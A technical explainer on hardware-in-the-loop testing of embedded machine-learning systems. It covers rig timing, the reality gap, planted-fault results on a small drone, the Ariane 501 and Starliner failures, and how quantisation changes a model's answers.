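# Hardware-in-the-loop testing of embedded machine-learning systems: what it can and cannot reveal about real physical behaviour

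## What a hardware-in-the-loop rig is

Hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) testing is a way to test a computer-controlled machine before running the whole machine. The computer that will control the machine is real and runs the software it will use in the product. A second computer simulates the machine, the ground it moves on and what its sensors would detect. Commands from the real computer move the simulated machine, and its new position determines the next sensor data. The whole set-up is called the rig. The simulated machine and its surroundings are called the plant model, because control engineers call the thing being controlled the "plant".

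An embedded machine-learning system is a trained model that runs on a computer inside a device such as a drone, a car or a wristband. Darvishi (2026), in *Embedded Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Edge Devices*, distinguishes mainly between two kinds of computer. A microcontroller may have a few tens or hundreds of kilobytes of working memory and no operating system. A single-board computer has a faster processor, more memory and a general-purpose operating system, but it uses more power and its timing is less predictable. On either one, sampling and control have to meet fixed deadlines, and the model's scores may be wrong. Designers therefore put thresholds, watchdog timers and fallback states around the model, and these safeguards need testing along with it.

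The running example is an invented delivery robot that weighs 100 kg and drives along pavements at 3 m/s, a jogging pace. A neural network on a small single-board computer takes 20 images a second from one forward camera and returns a steering command and a speed command. At full speed the robot carries ½ × 100 × 3² = 450 joules, about as much as a 46 kg weight dropped from one metre, so its builders want to find steering faults before it drives among pedestrians.

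### One cycle

Suppose the builders take the computer out of the robot, put it on a bench and connect it to a workstation. The workstation keeps a list of numbers, the state $x$: where the robot is, which way it points, how fast it moves. Every millisecond the workstation works out the next state from the present one and from the last command $u$ it received:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \Delta t\, f(x_k, u_k), \qquad y_k = h(x_k)$$

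Here $\Delta t$ is the length of the step, $f$ is the plant model's rule for how the state changes, and $h$ turns a state into the sensor reading $y$ that a robot in that state would get. A minimal $f$ for steering has two equations. The sideways offset from the middle of the path changes at the rate $v \sin\theta$, where $v$ is the speed and $\theta$ is the angle between the robot's heading and the path. The angle $\theta$ changes at the turning rate set by the steering command. A more realistic plant model also includes motors, tyres and slopes.

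After fifty steps, or 50 ms, the workstation renders the image that the camera would take from the new position, converts it to the real camera's format and sends it to the target computer (the processor and accelerator that will run the model in the product). The target computer resizes the picture, runs the network, applies the safety logic and sends out a steering command, as it would for any other image. The rig reads that command before it reaches any motor, and the workstation uses it as $u$ from the next step on. The plant model keeps running while the target computer works. If the target computer needs 40 ms, the model takes forty steps under the old command and the simulated robot moves 12 cm, as the real one would.

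*FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) uses a rig of this kind for self-driving software. A workstation running CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, is connected by Ethernet to an NVIDIA Jetson, a small computer with its own graphics processor. The Jetson processes three or six camera streams at 10 images a second and returns driving commands 100 times a second.

The builder has to decide where in the signal path the simulator takes over from the real hardware. Mandrioli, Nyberg Carlsson and Maggio (2023), in *Testing Abstractions for Cyber-Physical Control Systems*, list the usual options: read and write the processor's memory through a debug port, change the software so that it exchanges data with the simulator instead of the sensors, or build electronics that plug into the same pins as the real parts. The further this point is from the pins, the more of the product's low-level software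 the rig skips.

### Why the clock matters

Many robot simulators are what *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) calls step-driven. The physics advances only after the policy, the model that picks the robot's actions, has returned its answer. No simulated time passes while the model computes, so the action takes effect as if the computation had been instant, whereas a physical robot keeps moving during that time.

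Putting a real computer into such a loop does not fix this. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Inference Optimisations Survive the Closed Loop?*, ran SmolVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot motions, on a Jetson, while a PC simulated the robot and waited for each reply. They compared four versions that stored the model's weights at different precisions. The versions took between 0.83 and 1.01 seconds on average to compute a reply, and they succeeded in 66% to 82% of 50 attempts each, too few to tell their success rates apart. Huang and colleagues then checked the logged times against a one-second deadline, which is how long the robot's 20 planned actions would have lasted at 20 a second. The version with 16-bit weights met that deadline in all 395 requests. The slowest version, with part of its weights at 4 and 8 bits, missed it in all 423, yet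 it had completed 66% of its tasks on the rig.

How much this kind of waiting hides depends on whether the machine can stand still while it waits. *Homeward* (2026) added a quarter of a second of delay per decision to simulated robots in two ways. When the robot held its pose during the delay, the results of the paper's own method changed by at most 3.7 points. When the robot instead acted on images a quarter of a second old, the unmodified policies lost 15 to 48 points. A robot arm can hold its pose, but the delivery robot covers 75 cm in that quarter of a second. Speed matters as much as delay. In the simulated trials of *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026), a small car driven by a neural network stayed on its route even with 300 ms of added delay, but at 0.15 m/s it travelled less than 5 cm in that time, while the delivery robot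 would travel 90 cm.

One remedy, used by the benchmark in *Reflex* (2026), is to measure the model's computing time and add an equivalent delay to the simulation. A HIL rig doesn't need this estimate, because the model runs on the real computer, provided that one second of simulated motion also lasts one second on the wall clock. The plant model must therefore finish computing each step within the duration of that step, or the simulation falls behind. Suppose rendering slows the delivery robot's rig so that each 50 ms of simulated time takes 60 ms. A network that needs 55 ms per image would then keep up on the rig but drop images on the pavement.

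Real-time simulation is hard to achieve, and Mandrioli and colleagues describe a way to avoid it. The rig halts the target processor every millisecond, reads its outputs, advances the simulated physics, writes the new sensor values and lets the processor resume. This keeps the processor and the simulation on one clock, but the test misses anything that happens faster than once a millisecond. Fairly small timing errors can matter. In the same article, a simulated motor settled smoothly when its controller ran every 0.05 seconds and oscillated when the controller ran every 0.06. A wrong matrix multiplication in the software produced a very similar oscillation, so an engineer could not tell from the trace alone whether the fault was in the code or the hardware. If the oscillation remains when the same software runs on a simulated computer, the code is at fault.

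### The family of tests

That is the main reason for having several kinds of test, each simulating a different part of the system. In software-, processor-, hardware- and vehicle-in-the-loop testing, the first word names the part that is newly real.

| Test | What is real |
|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop (MIL) | Nothing: even the controller is a model of the software to come |
| Software-in-the-loop (SIL) | The product's software, on a development machine or an emulated processor |
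| Processor-in-the-loop (PIL) | The software and the processor it will run on |
| Hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) | At least the target computer; often also control boards, sensors or motors |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop (ViL) | The whole moving machine, with simulated sensor data |
| Mixed reality | The moving machine and its sensors, with simulated objects inserted into the sensor data |
| Full real-world test | Everything |

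The boundary between PIL and HIL is loose. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, distinguish the two in their tests of a neural network that points a small satellite at its target while keeping the Sun out of a sensor's view. They called the test PIL when the flight processor exchanged messages with a simulated satellite, and HIL once they had added a copy of the satellite's attitude control board, the electronics that carry out pointing commands. Huang and colleagues use "HIL" for a set-up whose only real part is the Jetson. This broader usage is more convenient and makes a PIL test the smallest kind of HIL test.

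The other labels are used just as loosely. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) drove a small model car around an indoor track. In their vehicle-in-the-loop (ViL) runs, motion-capture cameras tracked the real car, a simulator put a virtual car in the same place, and the driving model received images from the virtual car's camera. In the mixed-reality runs, the model received the real camera's images with virtual obstacles pasted in. But in every test, including the fully real ones, the driving model ran on a workstation instead of the car's on-board computer, so that the timing would be comparable.

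In a later survey of 235 studies, *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) point out that the labels do not determine which parts are real. They instead record six parts separately for each study: the road and weather, the other road users, the sensing, the estimate of the vehicle's own position, the brakes and steering, and the computer with its control software. The same list would help anyone reading a HIL result. Mandrioli and colleagues planted the same faults in several set-ups and found that a test lower in the table is not simply a better version of the one above it.

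### Closed and open loop

In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what it senses next, whereas in an open-loop test they do not. The usual example of an open-loop test is replay, in which the engineer feeds a recording to the model and compares its outputs with the right answers.

Suppose the delivery robot's network steers so that the robot holds a heading two degrees to the left of the path. In a replay, every frame has a two-degree error, which may be within tolerance, and the next frame comes from a recording in which a careful driver stayed in the middle. In closed loop, the robot drifts steadily sideways. After five seconds at 3 m/s it is 15 m × sin 2° ≈ 0.52 m off centre, possibly over the kerb, unless the network corrects itself once the kerb looms on one side of the image. The replay cannot show which of these would happen.

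Hobbs and colleagues criticise spacecraft testing for often relying on pre-recorded data, which checks that the software runs on the flight computer but not how it behaves over time. Their ten closed-loop PIL tests revealed an error in the calculation of the pointing commands. The tests also showed that the network was sending commands too often for the satellite to settle between manoeuvres. Pre-recorded data could not have shown this, because the recorded motion does not change in response to the network's commands.

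One-way tests are sound when the machine has almost no effect on its own input. *Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulations* (2022), a historical review from the University of Maribor, gives the example of a simulated building shaken by a measured earthquake, where the building's effect on the earthquake is negligible. Steering by camera is nearly the opposite case, because each steering command changes what the camera sees next.

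### The reality gap

A hardware-in-the-loop rig is still partly a simulation, even when it has the right parts running in a closed loop at the right speed. The reality gap is the difference between a system's behaviour in a test set-up and its behaviour in the real world. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco divide it into a perception gap (simulated sensors deliver different data from real ones), an actuation gap (the simulated vehicle responds differently from a real one to the same command) and the behaviour gap that results from both.

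The gap between the rig and the real system can produce two kinds of misleading test result. A false pass is a test passed on the rig where the real system would fail. A false alarm is a test failed on the rig where the real system would succeed. For example, suppose the delivery robot is moving at 3 m/s with an obstacle 1 m ahead, and computing time is zero. If the plant model brakes at 6 m/s², the simulated robot stops in 3²/(2 × 6) = 0.75 m and passes. If the real brakes manage only 4 m/s², the real robot needs 1.125 m and hits the obstacle, so the pass was false. Now suppose the real brakes match the model, but the rig's image link adds a 100 ms rig delay that the product does not have. The simulated robot travels 30 cm before braking, so it needs 1.05 m and collides. The real robot would stop with 25 cm to spare, so the failure is a false alarm. Engineers may then spend days looking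 for a defect that exists only on the rig, whereas a false pass leaves a real defect in the shipped product.

The gap between simulated and real behaviour is sometimes small. After the satellite flew, Hobbs and colleagues reran their ground tests from the flight's actual starting conditions, and the simulated attitude was mostly within 5 degrees of the real one. The largest differences came while the satellite settled after big turns. This is encouraging for a machine in orbit, but the rig did not have to simulate contact with the ground, and the tests involved no camera or other perception.

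### Origins, and what a learned model changes

The method comes from aerospace, where engineers used it to test flight controls and missile guidance. *History of flight motion simulators used for hardware-in-the-loop testing* (Carter and Willis, 1998) describes machines with up to nine axes of rotation for testing infrared missile seekers. Car makers adopted the method in the 1990s to test the electronic control units that run engines and brakes.

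The controllers in those systems were mostly equations that engineers had written down, and most still are. Mandrioli and colleagues cite an industrial survey in which 97% of controllers were PID controllers, which compute a command from the present error, its running total and its rate of change. A slightly different reading produces a slightly different command. With a neural network, a small change in the input is not guaranteed to produce only a small change in the output, which also depends on details of the input, the arithmetic and the timing that a conventional test could often ignore.

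Image compression and in-camera processing alone can change how a model classifies an image. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) cites experiments by Cidon and colleagues on mobile phones and similar devices, in which 14–17% of images received different classifications on different device models.

Differences in arithmetic can change a model's answers even when the input is identical. Michelson, Muric and colleagues (2026), in *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment*, gave small language models multiple-choice questions about drone missions on a Mac and on a Qualcomm robotics board, using the same model file and prompts. One model scored 69.3% on the Mac and 68.3% on the board, but 224 of its 1,999 answers differed. When Michelson and colleagues reran 20 of the changed questions three times on each machine, all 20 disagreements recurred every time. The experiment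 compared two complete software stacks, so it cannot show that the chip caused the differences, but anyone deploying the model gets the whole stack anyway. A test on the Mac would have examined a system that answers about one question in nine differently from the one on the drone.

The board also took about 12 times as long to produce each answer. Mission-level decisions don't need to be made within milliseconds, but steering and grasping are more sensitive to delay. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that slowing a robot's network from its normal response time of about 5 ms to 60 ms made the robot's motion jittery and substantially reduced its performance.

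## Choosing which parts are real and which are simulated

A rig gives direct evidence about a part only if the part is physically present and the test makes it do its normal job. Conclusions about anything else rest on assumptions. Suppose the delivery robot's rig has the real computer and a simulated steering motor. A successful run shows that the network can steer the robot from that computer, provided the real motor responds as the simulated one does. More runs on the same rig cannot test whether it does.

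A part can be present in a test setup without being used. Mandrioli and colleagues ran HIL tests on a complete small drone, including its motion sensor, but they changed the drone's software so that it never read the sensor. The simulator wrote the readings into the processor's memory instead. The tests therefore gave no evidence about the sensor or the code that reads it.

A part can also do less work on the rig than in the product. *aerial-autonomy-stack* (Panerati, Sajjadi and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source drone framework that can run object detection on a real Jetson while a workstation simulates the drone. One purpose is to find out whether the Jetson gets hot enough to slow itself down. By default, the simulated camera sends 320 × 240 pixels eight times a second, while the real camera sends 1280 × 720 pixels sixty times a second, or 90 times as many pixels per second. At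 the default settings, the Jetson would do much less work than in flight and stay cooler. A builder who wants evidence about heat has to raise the settings first, which the framework allows.

### Listing the parts and the assumptions

Lambertenghi and colleagues record six components for each study, from the road and weather to the computer, and these make a good checklist. The builder marks each one as real, simulated or absent, where "absent" means that nothing represents it, as when a simulated street has no pedestrians. For every component that isn't real, the builder writes down what would have to be true for the rig's results to hold on the actual machine.

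For the delivery robot's bench rig, the list might look like this:

| Component | On the rig | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Simulated | The rendered pavements include the kerbs, shadows and surfaces that the robot will meet |
| Actors | Absent | The robot steers the same way with people around it |
| Perception | Simulated | The network reacts to a rendered image as it would to the camera's own |
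| Localisation | Simulated | The robot's position estimate is as good as the simulator's exact position |
| Actuation | Simulated | The robot turns and brakes as the plant model does |
| Computer | Real | The bench cools and powers it as the robot would |

The assumptions are more useful when they include numbers. "The actuation model is accurate" is hard to test. But if the plant model turns the wheels to the commanded angle instantly, the assumption is that the real steering takes almost no time, and an engineer can check that on the robot with a stopwatch or a slow-motion video. If the real motor needs 0.15 seconds, a robot moving at 3 m/s travels 45 cm before its wheels reach the angle the network commanded. The same applies to localisation. A robot that measures distance from its wheel turns with a 1% error is 2 m out after 200 m, while the simulated robot always has its exact position.

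The last step is to note beside each assumption which other test checks it, or that no test does. This takes an afternoon, and would have mattered more than any other step in the rocket failure described below.

Some components are partly real, and Lambertenghi and colleagues use a finer scale for them. A real camera image with a virtual pedestrian pasted into it counts as "mixed". They also distinguish whether the content is real from whether any physical equipment ran during the test. A recording from a real camera is real content, but no camera operates when an engineer replays it. A simulator that engineers have tuned on measurements from the real machine still counts as simulated. The tuning is a good reason to believe the simulator's assumptions, but a run on the rig doesn't test them again.

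Localisation is the row researchers most often pass over. None of the 235 studies in their survey chose it as the aspect of the reality gap to address, although seven dealt with it in some way. Real embedded computers are also rarer than the popularity of the term "HIL" suggests. Of the 179 studies that tried to narrow the gap, 56 combined simulation with real equipment. That equipment included a vehicle driving on a road or track in 28 studies, and was a vehicle's control unit in only six.

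### What each kind of rig makes real

Most rigs for embedded models are signal-level rigs, load rigs or vehicle-in-the-loop tests. A signal-level rig exchanges only data or low-power electrical signals with the target computer and has no real moving parts. A load rig adds real motors, brakes or gears, and other machines apply the simulated forces to them. The table shows what each type can give direct evidence about for a machine that steers by camera. "Numerics" covers rounding and quantisation (storing a network's numbers at lower precision to make it smaller and faster).

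| Property | Signal-level rig | Load rig | Vehicle-in-the-loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerics | Real | Real | Real if the model runs on board |
| Timing | Real for computing; simulated for camera and motors | Real for computing and motors; simulated for camera | Real, apart from the delay in producing and sending the images |
| Heat in the computer | Real chip, bench cooling | Real chip, bench cooling | Real if the model runs on board, in that day's weather |
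| Sensor noise | Simulated | Real for sensors on the motors; simulated for camera | Real for motion sensors; simulated for camera |
| Friction | Simulated | Real inside motors, gears and brakes; simulated at the tyre | Real |
| Wear | Absent | Real for the mounted parts, if the test runs long enough | Real for one vehicle at its present age |
| Road or air | Simulated | Simulated, as a force on the shaft | Real for the machine's motion; simulated in the images |

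The numerics in the table are real only if the rig runs the same model file and software versions as the product. Heat is real only if the computer is in its own housing, because a board on an open bench cools much better than one under the robot's plastic lid. Moving the housing onto the bench is one of the cheapest improvements a builder can make.

The load rig is the easiest of the three to misinterpret because its motors really turn and heat up. To imitate a 5% slope, the load machine has to push back with 100 × 9.81 × 0.05 ≈ 49 newtons at the rim of the 100 kg delivery robot's wheels. The motor then draws the current it would draw on a real slope. But the 49 newtons comes from the plant model, and if the real tyre would slip on wet leaves, the rig still turns the wheel as if it gripped.

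Vehicle-in-the-loop testing uses the most real parts, but every test involves a moving robot with 450 joules of kinetic energy, and tests can run no faster than real time. The images are also still simulated. A team mainly concerned with whether a quantised network still steers well can get that evidence from a signal-level rig, which can run overnight.

### Why the name "HIL" settles nothing

A published result labelled "hardware-in-the-loop" may belong in almost any column of that table. For *Learning Perception-Aware Agile Flight in Cluttered Environments*, Song, Shi and colleagues (2022) flew a real 540-gram racing drone at up to 54 km/h in an indoor arena. A motion-capture system tracked the drone, and a computer rendered the depth images that a camera would have recorded if the arena had been full of trees and walls. A neural network turned those images into flight commands. Song and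 colleagues call this hardware-in-the-loop simulation, but the network ran on a workstation, which sent commands to the drone by radio 50 times a second.

The test is good evidence about flight because the drone's motors, vibration and aerodynamics were all real, as were the delays in the radio link, and the network handled them. The network took about 1.4 ms to process an image, but that does not show how long it would take on an on-board computer light enough for the drone to carry.

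Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *BENCH2ADVLM*, use the same term in yet another sense. They tested vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, on two small wheeled robots in a physical test area. A second model turned each answer into steering, throttle and brake values. The robot carried out the command for half a second, took a new picture and sent it back. Both models ran on a server because the robots' computers were too weak to run them.

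| Work | Surroundings | Sensor data | Vehicle motion | Computer that runs the model or controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Simulated trees and walls | Simulated depth images | Real | Workstation |
| Zhang and colleagues | Real, at small scale | Real | Real | Server |
| Panerati and colleagues | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Real Jetson |
| Mandrioli and colleagues | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Real flight board |

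All four works call their set-up hardware-in-the-loop (HIL). If the term requires at least a real target computer, only the last two qualify. Song and colleagues' set-up is closer to vehicle-in-the-loop testing, and Zhang and colleagues' is a small real-world test with the computer moved off the vehicle. This does not make their results wrong, but a reader who sees "HIL" in Song and colleagues' abstract could conclude that the network is fast enough for the drone's own processor, which nobody tested. Panerati and colleagues' rig has a real computer but no real air, so a reader could wrongly assume that it tested real aerodynamics.

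### Ten faults in one drone

Mandrioli and colleagues measured how much these choices matter by planting the same ten software faults in a Crazyflie, a small open-source quadcopter, and comparing a SIL set-up, a HIL set-up and real flight. The drone estimates its position with a Kalman filter, which combines noisy measurements from a motion sensor, a downward-facing camera and a laser rangefinder. PID controllers turn the estimate into motor commands.

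In the SIL set-up, an emulator called Renode imitated the drone's processor and ran the drone's compiled program. It also imitated the motion sensor down to the level at which the program reads it. In the HIL set-up, the program ran on the drone's own board, and the rig paused the processor every millisecond to keep it in step with the simulator. Both set-ups used the same physics simulator. Two of the ten faults had occurred in the Crazyflie's software, and the manufacturer's engineers suggested them because they had been hard to reproduce. Mandrioli and colleagues wrote the other eight from surveys of common faults in robots.

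With each fault in place, the drone flew the same ten-second routine once in each set-up, rising to half a metre and then moving sideways in 20 cm steps. The score was the squared distance between the commanded and actual positions, summed over the flight, so lower was better. Without any fault, the score was 134 in SIL, 135 in HIL and 202 in real flight, where the drone's own position estimate had to stand in for its true position. A real flight counted as disturbed if its score rose by more than about 20.

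| Fault | Real flight | HIL | SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor command rounds down to zero | Disturbed | Disturbed | Disturbed |
| Position estimate starts 1.5 m off | Disturbed | Disturbed | Disturbed |
| Speed estimate uses inconsistent gyroscope data | Disturbed | Disturbed | Disturbed |
| Matrix update in the Kalman filter overwrites its own inputs | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| Kalman filter waits on a software timer, not on the sensor's signal | Normal | Normal | Disturbed |
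| Software times the camera readings with a different timer | Normal | Normal | Disturbed |
| Driver swaps the two bytes of each accelerometer reading | Disturbed | Normal | Disturbed |
| Driver swaps two gyroscope axes | Disturbed | Normal | Disturbed |
| System clock ticks at 800 Hz, not 1,000 Hz | Disturbed | Normal | Normal |
| Two parts of the program disagree on the format of the motor command | Normal | Disturbed | Disturbed |

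HIL and SIL each agreed with real flight on six of ten faults, but HIL's errors were mostly missed disturbances and SIL's were mostly false alarms. Of the six faults that disturbed real flight, HIL missed three and SIL missed one. HIL raised one false alarm and SIL raised three.

The two sensor-driver faults made the real drone crash at once, with scores above 200,000. In HIL both scored 134, which looked like a normal flight. The simulator wrote its readings directly into memory, bypassing the driver, so the processor never ran the faulty lines. The emulator ran them, so SIL caught both faults. A similar fault in the delivery robot would be a camera driver that swaps the red and blue channels of each image. If the rig feeds finished images to the network, the test can't reveal this fault.

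Both set-ups missed the slow clock for another reason. The simulator advanced the physics by one millisecond at each tick of the drone's own clock, so when the clock ran slow, the simulated drone also fell more slowly, which a real drone would not do. On the delivery robot, a clock that ran 20% slow would cut the 20 images a second to 16, and the robot would travel about 19 cm between images instead of 15. A rig that runs the physics in real time would reveal this, as Mandrioli and colleagues point out for their own HIL set-up, but one timed by the robot's clock would not.

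The false alarm came from a change made for testing. One part of the program stored the motor command as a fraction below 1, and another part expected a whole number. In normal flight the program writes this variable but never reads it, so the mismatch is harmless. On the rig, however, the motors were disconnected, and the altered program read the variable to work out whether the drone was in the air. It got the wrong answer, which upset the position estimate. Mandrioli and colleagues note that the result can also be read as correctly identifying dead code that should be removed.

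The tests could agree with real flight and still miss a bug. The overwritten matrix inputs are a coding error, but the drone flew normally with them in every set-up, including real flight, because feedback control corrected for the damage. Mandrioli and colleagues warn that this bug invalidates the design's theoretical guarantees and might affect flight in wind. The rigs also failed to reproduce some of the real drone's behaviour with the correct software. Four of 30 real flights with that software crashed immediately, possibly because moving parts inside the motion sensor had stuck. The simulated set-ups gave the same result every time for the same inputs, so 30 runs on either would have shown no crash.

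The emulator found the sensor-driver faults and the real hardware didn't, which disproves the assumption engineers tend to make that a more realistic set-up finds every fault a less realistic one does, and more. Mandrioli and colleagues therefore recommend making the set-ups differ as much as possible in what they leave out, instead of making each one as realistic as possible. If a fault appears in one set-up but not in another, it probably lies in something that only one of them contains, so the engineer has much less to search. The researchers add that custom electronics feeding the sensor pins would have let HIL catch the driver faults, but would also have made those faults harder to locate.

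The advice is sound, though the experiment supports it less clearly than it might seem to. SIL exposed every fault that HIL exposed. Four faults disturbed the drone in SIL but not in HIL. Two of these were real problems, and the other two were false alarms caused by the emulator's poor timekeeping. HIL's contribution was to clear those false alarms. An engineer could not tell the two kinds apart from the disagreement alone, but could do so from the list of assumptions. SIL was more believable about drivers because it ran the sensor driver and HIL did not, while HIL was more believable about timing because it used the real board.

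These results come from one drone, flown through one manoeuvre per fault, with conventional controllers and no neural network. Mandrioli and colleagues chose the faults to cover different categories, so the three misses out of six do not estimate how many faults HIL misses in general. Custom interface hardware, which they did not use, would have changed the HIL column. The causes of the misses apply to other machines better than the counts do. For example, any rig that bypasses a driver cannot reveal errors in that driver, whatever the controller.

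### Ariane 501: the unit that was only simulated

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, a unit with its own computer that measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The rocket carried two of these units, running identical software. The software tried to convert a 64-bit number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit whole number, but the value was above the 16-bit maximum of 32,767. The backup unit shut down, and the active one followed within a tenth of a second. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as flight data, swivelling the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

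The routine came from Ariane 4 and did nothing useful after lift-off. It had been harmless on Ariane 4 because that rocket gained horizontal speed at one-fifth the rate, so the number stayed small.

The ground tests included a large number of closed-loop simulations of the whole flight, with the real main computer and many other real items of equipment. The two inertial units were not among them. Software modules produced their output instead. The project had originally planned to include the real units and feed them simulated signals through a test connector, but reversed the decision in 1992. The Board lists four reasons:

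- The units had already passed their own qualification tests.
- The electronics that would create the test signals were not precise enough for the navigation software.
- Engineers could simulate a failing unit only with a model, not with the real thing.
- The units worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the simulation in steps of 6, which would have complicated the connection.

These arguments are familiar to rig builders, and the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board accepted that they were technically valid. The first was the problem, because it meant the system tests relied on earlier tests of the units themselves. The units' tests were rigorous, and even went beyond the conditions expected for Ariane 5, but they never included the Ariane 5 trajectory because the project partners had agreed to leave it out of the units' specification. The engineers did connect real units to the main computer in some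 open-loop tests, but as far as the Board could tell, these checked only the wiring and basic communication.

The Board found that the project could have included almost the entire unit in the closed-loop simulations, and that doing so could have detected the failure. After the accident, investigators ran the units' software in a simulated environment with the actual flight's trajectory, and it failed in the same way, which supports this finding. The Board thought it clearly better to include the real unit, even if imprecise signals made the simulation less accurate, because engineers could demonstrate the accuracy of the guidance separately, by analysis and computer simulation.

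The same kind of fault could easily get into the delivery robot. Suppose its wheel-speed driver comes from an older model that drove at 1 m/s and stores the speed in centimetres per second as a signed 8-bit number, which can't exceed 127. That is enough for the 100 stored at 1 m/s, but not for the 300 needed at 3 m/s. A bench rig that bypasses the driver and supplies the speed directly to the steering software would miss this fault every time.

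The Board recommended a test facility with "as much real equipment as technically feasible" and complete closed-loop tests before every mission. Taken literally, this conflicts with the advice of Mandrioli and colleagues not to make every set-up as detailed as possible. Both can be followed if each critical part is real and working in at least one closed-loop test, under the conditions of the actual job. The other set-ups can then leave it out. In *Ariane 501* (1996), its announcement of the findings, the European Space Agency similarly promised real equipment wherever possible, the real trajectory in tests of the inertial units, and deliberate overlap between the tests of equipment, stages and the whole system. Overlap costs money and looks wasteful on a test plan, but without it two careful teams can both miss a gap like the one in 1992.

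### Starliner: emulators that were not close enough

Boeing's Starliner capsule made its first orbital flight in December 2019, without a crew. According to NASA's summary of its joint review with Boeing, the capsule was meant to set its mission clock from its Atlas V rocket. A coding error made it copy the time before the final part of the countdown, when the rocket sets the correct time. After separation, the capsule therefore carried out the wrong manoeuvres for its actual position in the mission. Its thrusters fired excessively, ten of them failed, and it entered the wrong orbit (NASASpaceflight, 2026). It could not reach the International Space Station but landed safely (AVweb, *NASA, Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Review*).

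The clock error prompted NASA and Boeing to look through the software for other phases of the flight. They found another mistake, in the sequence that separates the crew capsule from its service module, and corrected it in time for the return.

The review team's first 61 corrective actions included better end-to-end tests, with simulations or emulators "similar enough to the actual flight system to adequately uncover issues". This implies that the stand-ins used in the ground tests had not been close enough to the real parts. But NASA's summary doesn't name the emulator at fault or describe how it differed, so this case is weaker evidence than Ariane 501 about any particular part. A test in which the capsule read its time from a faithful copy of the rocket's countdown, from before the terminal count to separation, would probably have exposed the clock error.

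In Starliner's case the faulty exchange was between two machines. The six components in the checklist above come from research on cars and don't cover such exchanges, so a builder should add a row for every other computer that the product takes data from. Panerati and colleagues treat the link between drones as a separate part. In their second HIL mode, each drone's Jetson exchanges data with the others over the actual radios, so interference and dropped connections are real while the flight is still simulated.

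The delivery robot might get its clock time and route from a remote server over the mobile network. If every run on the rig starts with the clock already set, the test leaves out the start-up exchange with the server. If the robot's clock is half a second behind the server's, the robot can treat a position report that is half a second old as new and misjudge its position on the pavement by 1.5 m.

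## Running the trained model on its real computer

A HIL rig gives better evidence about the target computer than about any other part of the robot. During training, the delivery robot's network ran in 32-bit numbers on a large graphics card with no other work to do. On the robot, it runs in numbers with fewer bits, through different software, on a small chip that has other jobs. Each of these changes can alter or delay the network's answers, and an engineer can measure these effects on a bench.

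### Smaller numbers

The most common form of quantisation uses 8-bit integers, which take a quarter of the memory of 32-bit numbers. An 8-bit integer has only 256 possible values, so the software rounds each number $x$ to one of 256 evenly spaced steps:

$$q = \text{clip}\left(\text{round}\left(\frac{x}{s}\right) + z,\ -128,\ 127\right), \qquad \hat{x} = s\,(q - z)$$

The scale $s$ is the size of one step, and the zero point $z$ is the integer that represents zero. "Clip" replaces any value outside the range with the nearest limit. The network then calculates with $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$.

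*INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra, 2026) uses $s = 0.003922$ and $z = -128$ for images whose brightness runs from 0 to 1. A brightness of 0.5 gives 0.5 / 0.003922 = 127.49, which rounds to 127 and becomes −1 after adding the zero point. Converting back gives 127 × 0.003922 = 0.498. For values inside the range, the rounding error is at most half a step, or about 0.002. A value of 1.2 would need the integer 178, which is above the INT8 maximum of 127, so it is stored as 127 and comes back as 1.0.

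The choice of scale is therefore a compromise between precision and range. Suppose the delivery robot's last layer outputs a steering angle. If the 256 values cover −30° to +30°, the steps are 0.24° apart, which is fine. If they cover −90° to +90°, the steps are 0.71° apart and any correction smaller than 0.35° rounds to zero, so the robot drifts until it needs a larger correction and weaves along the pavement. If they cover only −10° to +10°, the robot cannot steer more sharply than 10° and runs wide on tight corners. Engineers usually set the range by passing sample images through the network, and a sample without tight corners would make the range too narrow.

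Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra counted how often quantisation changed an image classifier's answer. It changed 27 of 1,000 answers for a small network, and 40 and 34 of 500 for two larger ones, MobileNetV2 and ResNet50V2. The accuracy measured before quantisation is therefore that of a slightly different model, although a changed answer is not always worse. The small network had been unsure about most of the answers that changed, with an average confidence of 0.42 against 0.83 for all images, so a comparison on clear, easy images would miss most of the changes.

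Quantisation can also make networks faster, depending on the chip. On a Raspberry Pi 5, a single-board computer, ResNet50V2 took 149 ms per image in 32-bit numbers and 30 ms in 8-bit ones. The Pi 5's processor has an instruction that multiplies and adds four pairs of 8-bit numbers at once. The older Pi 4 lacks this instruction, and its 8-bit version took 138 ms, no faster than the 32-bit one. The delivery robot has 50 ms per image, so of these combinations only the 8-bit network on the Pi 5 would keep up.

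### The same model, different answers

A runtime is the software that executes a trained model. It usually contains several versions of each calculation, written for different chips. These versions may add numbers in different orders, which can change the result because of rounding. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1.00 + 0.004 to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and then 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. A network does this kind of sum millions of times per image.

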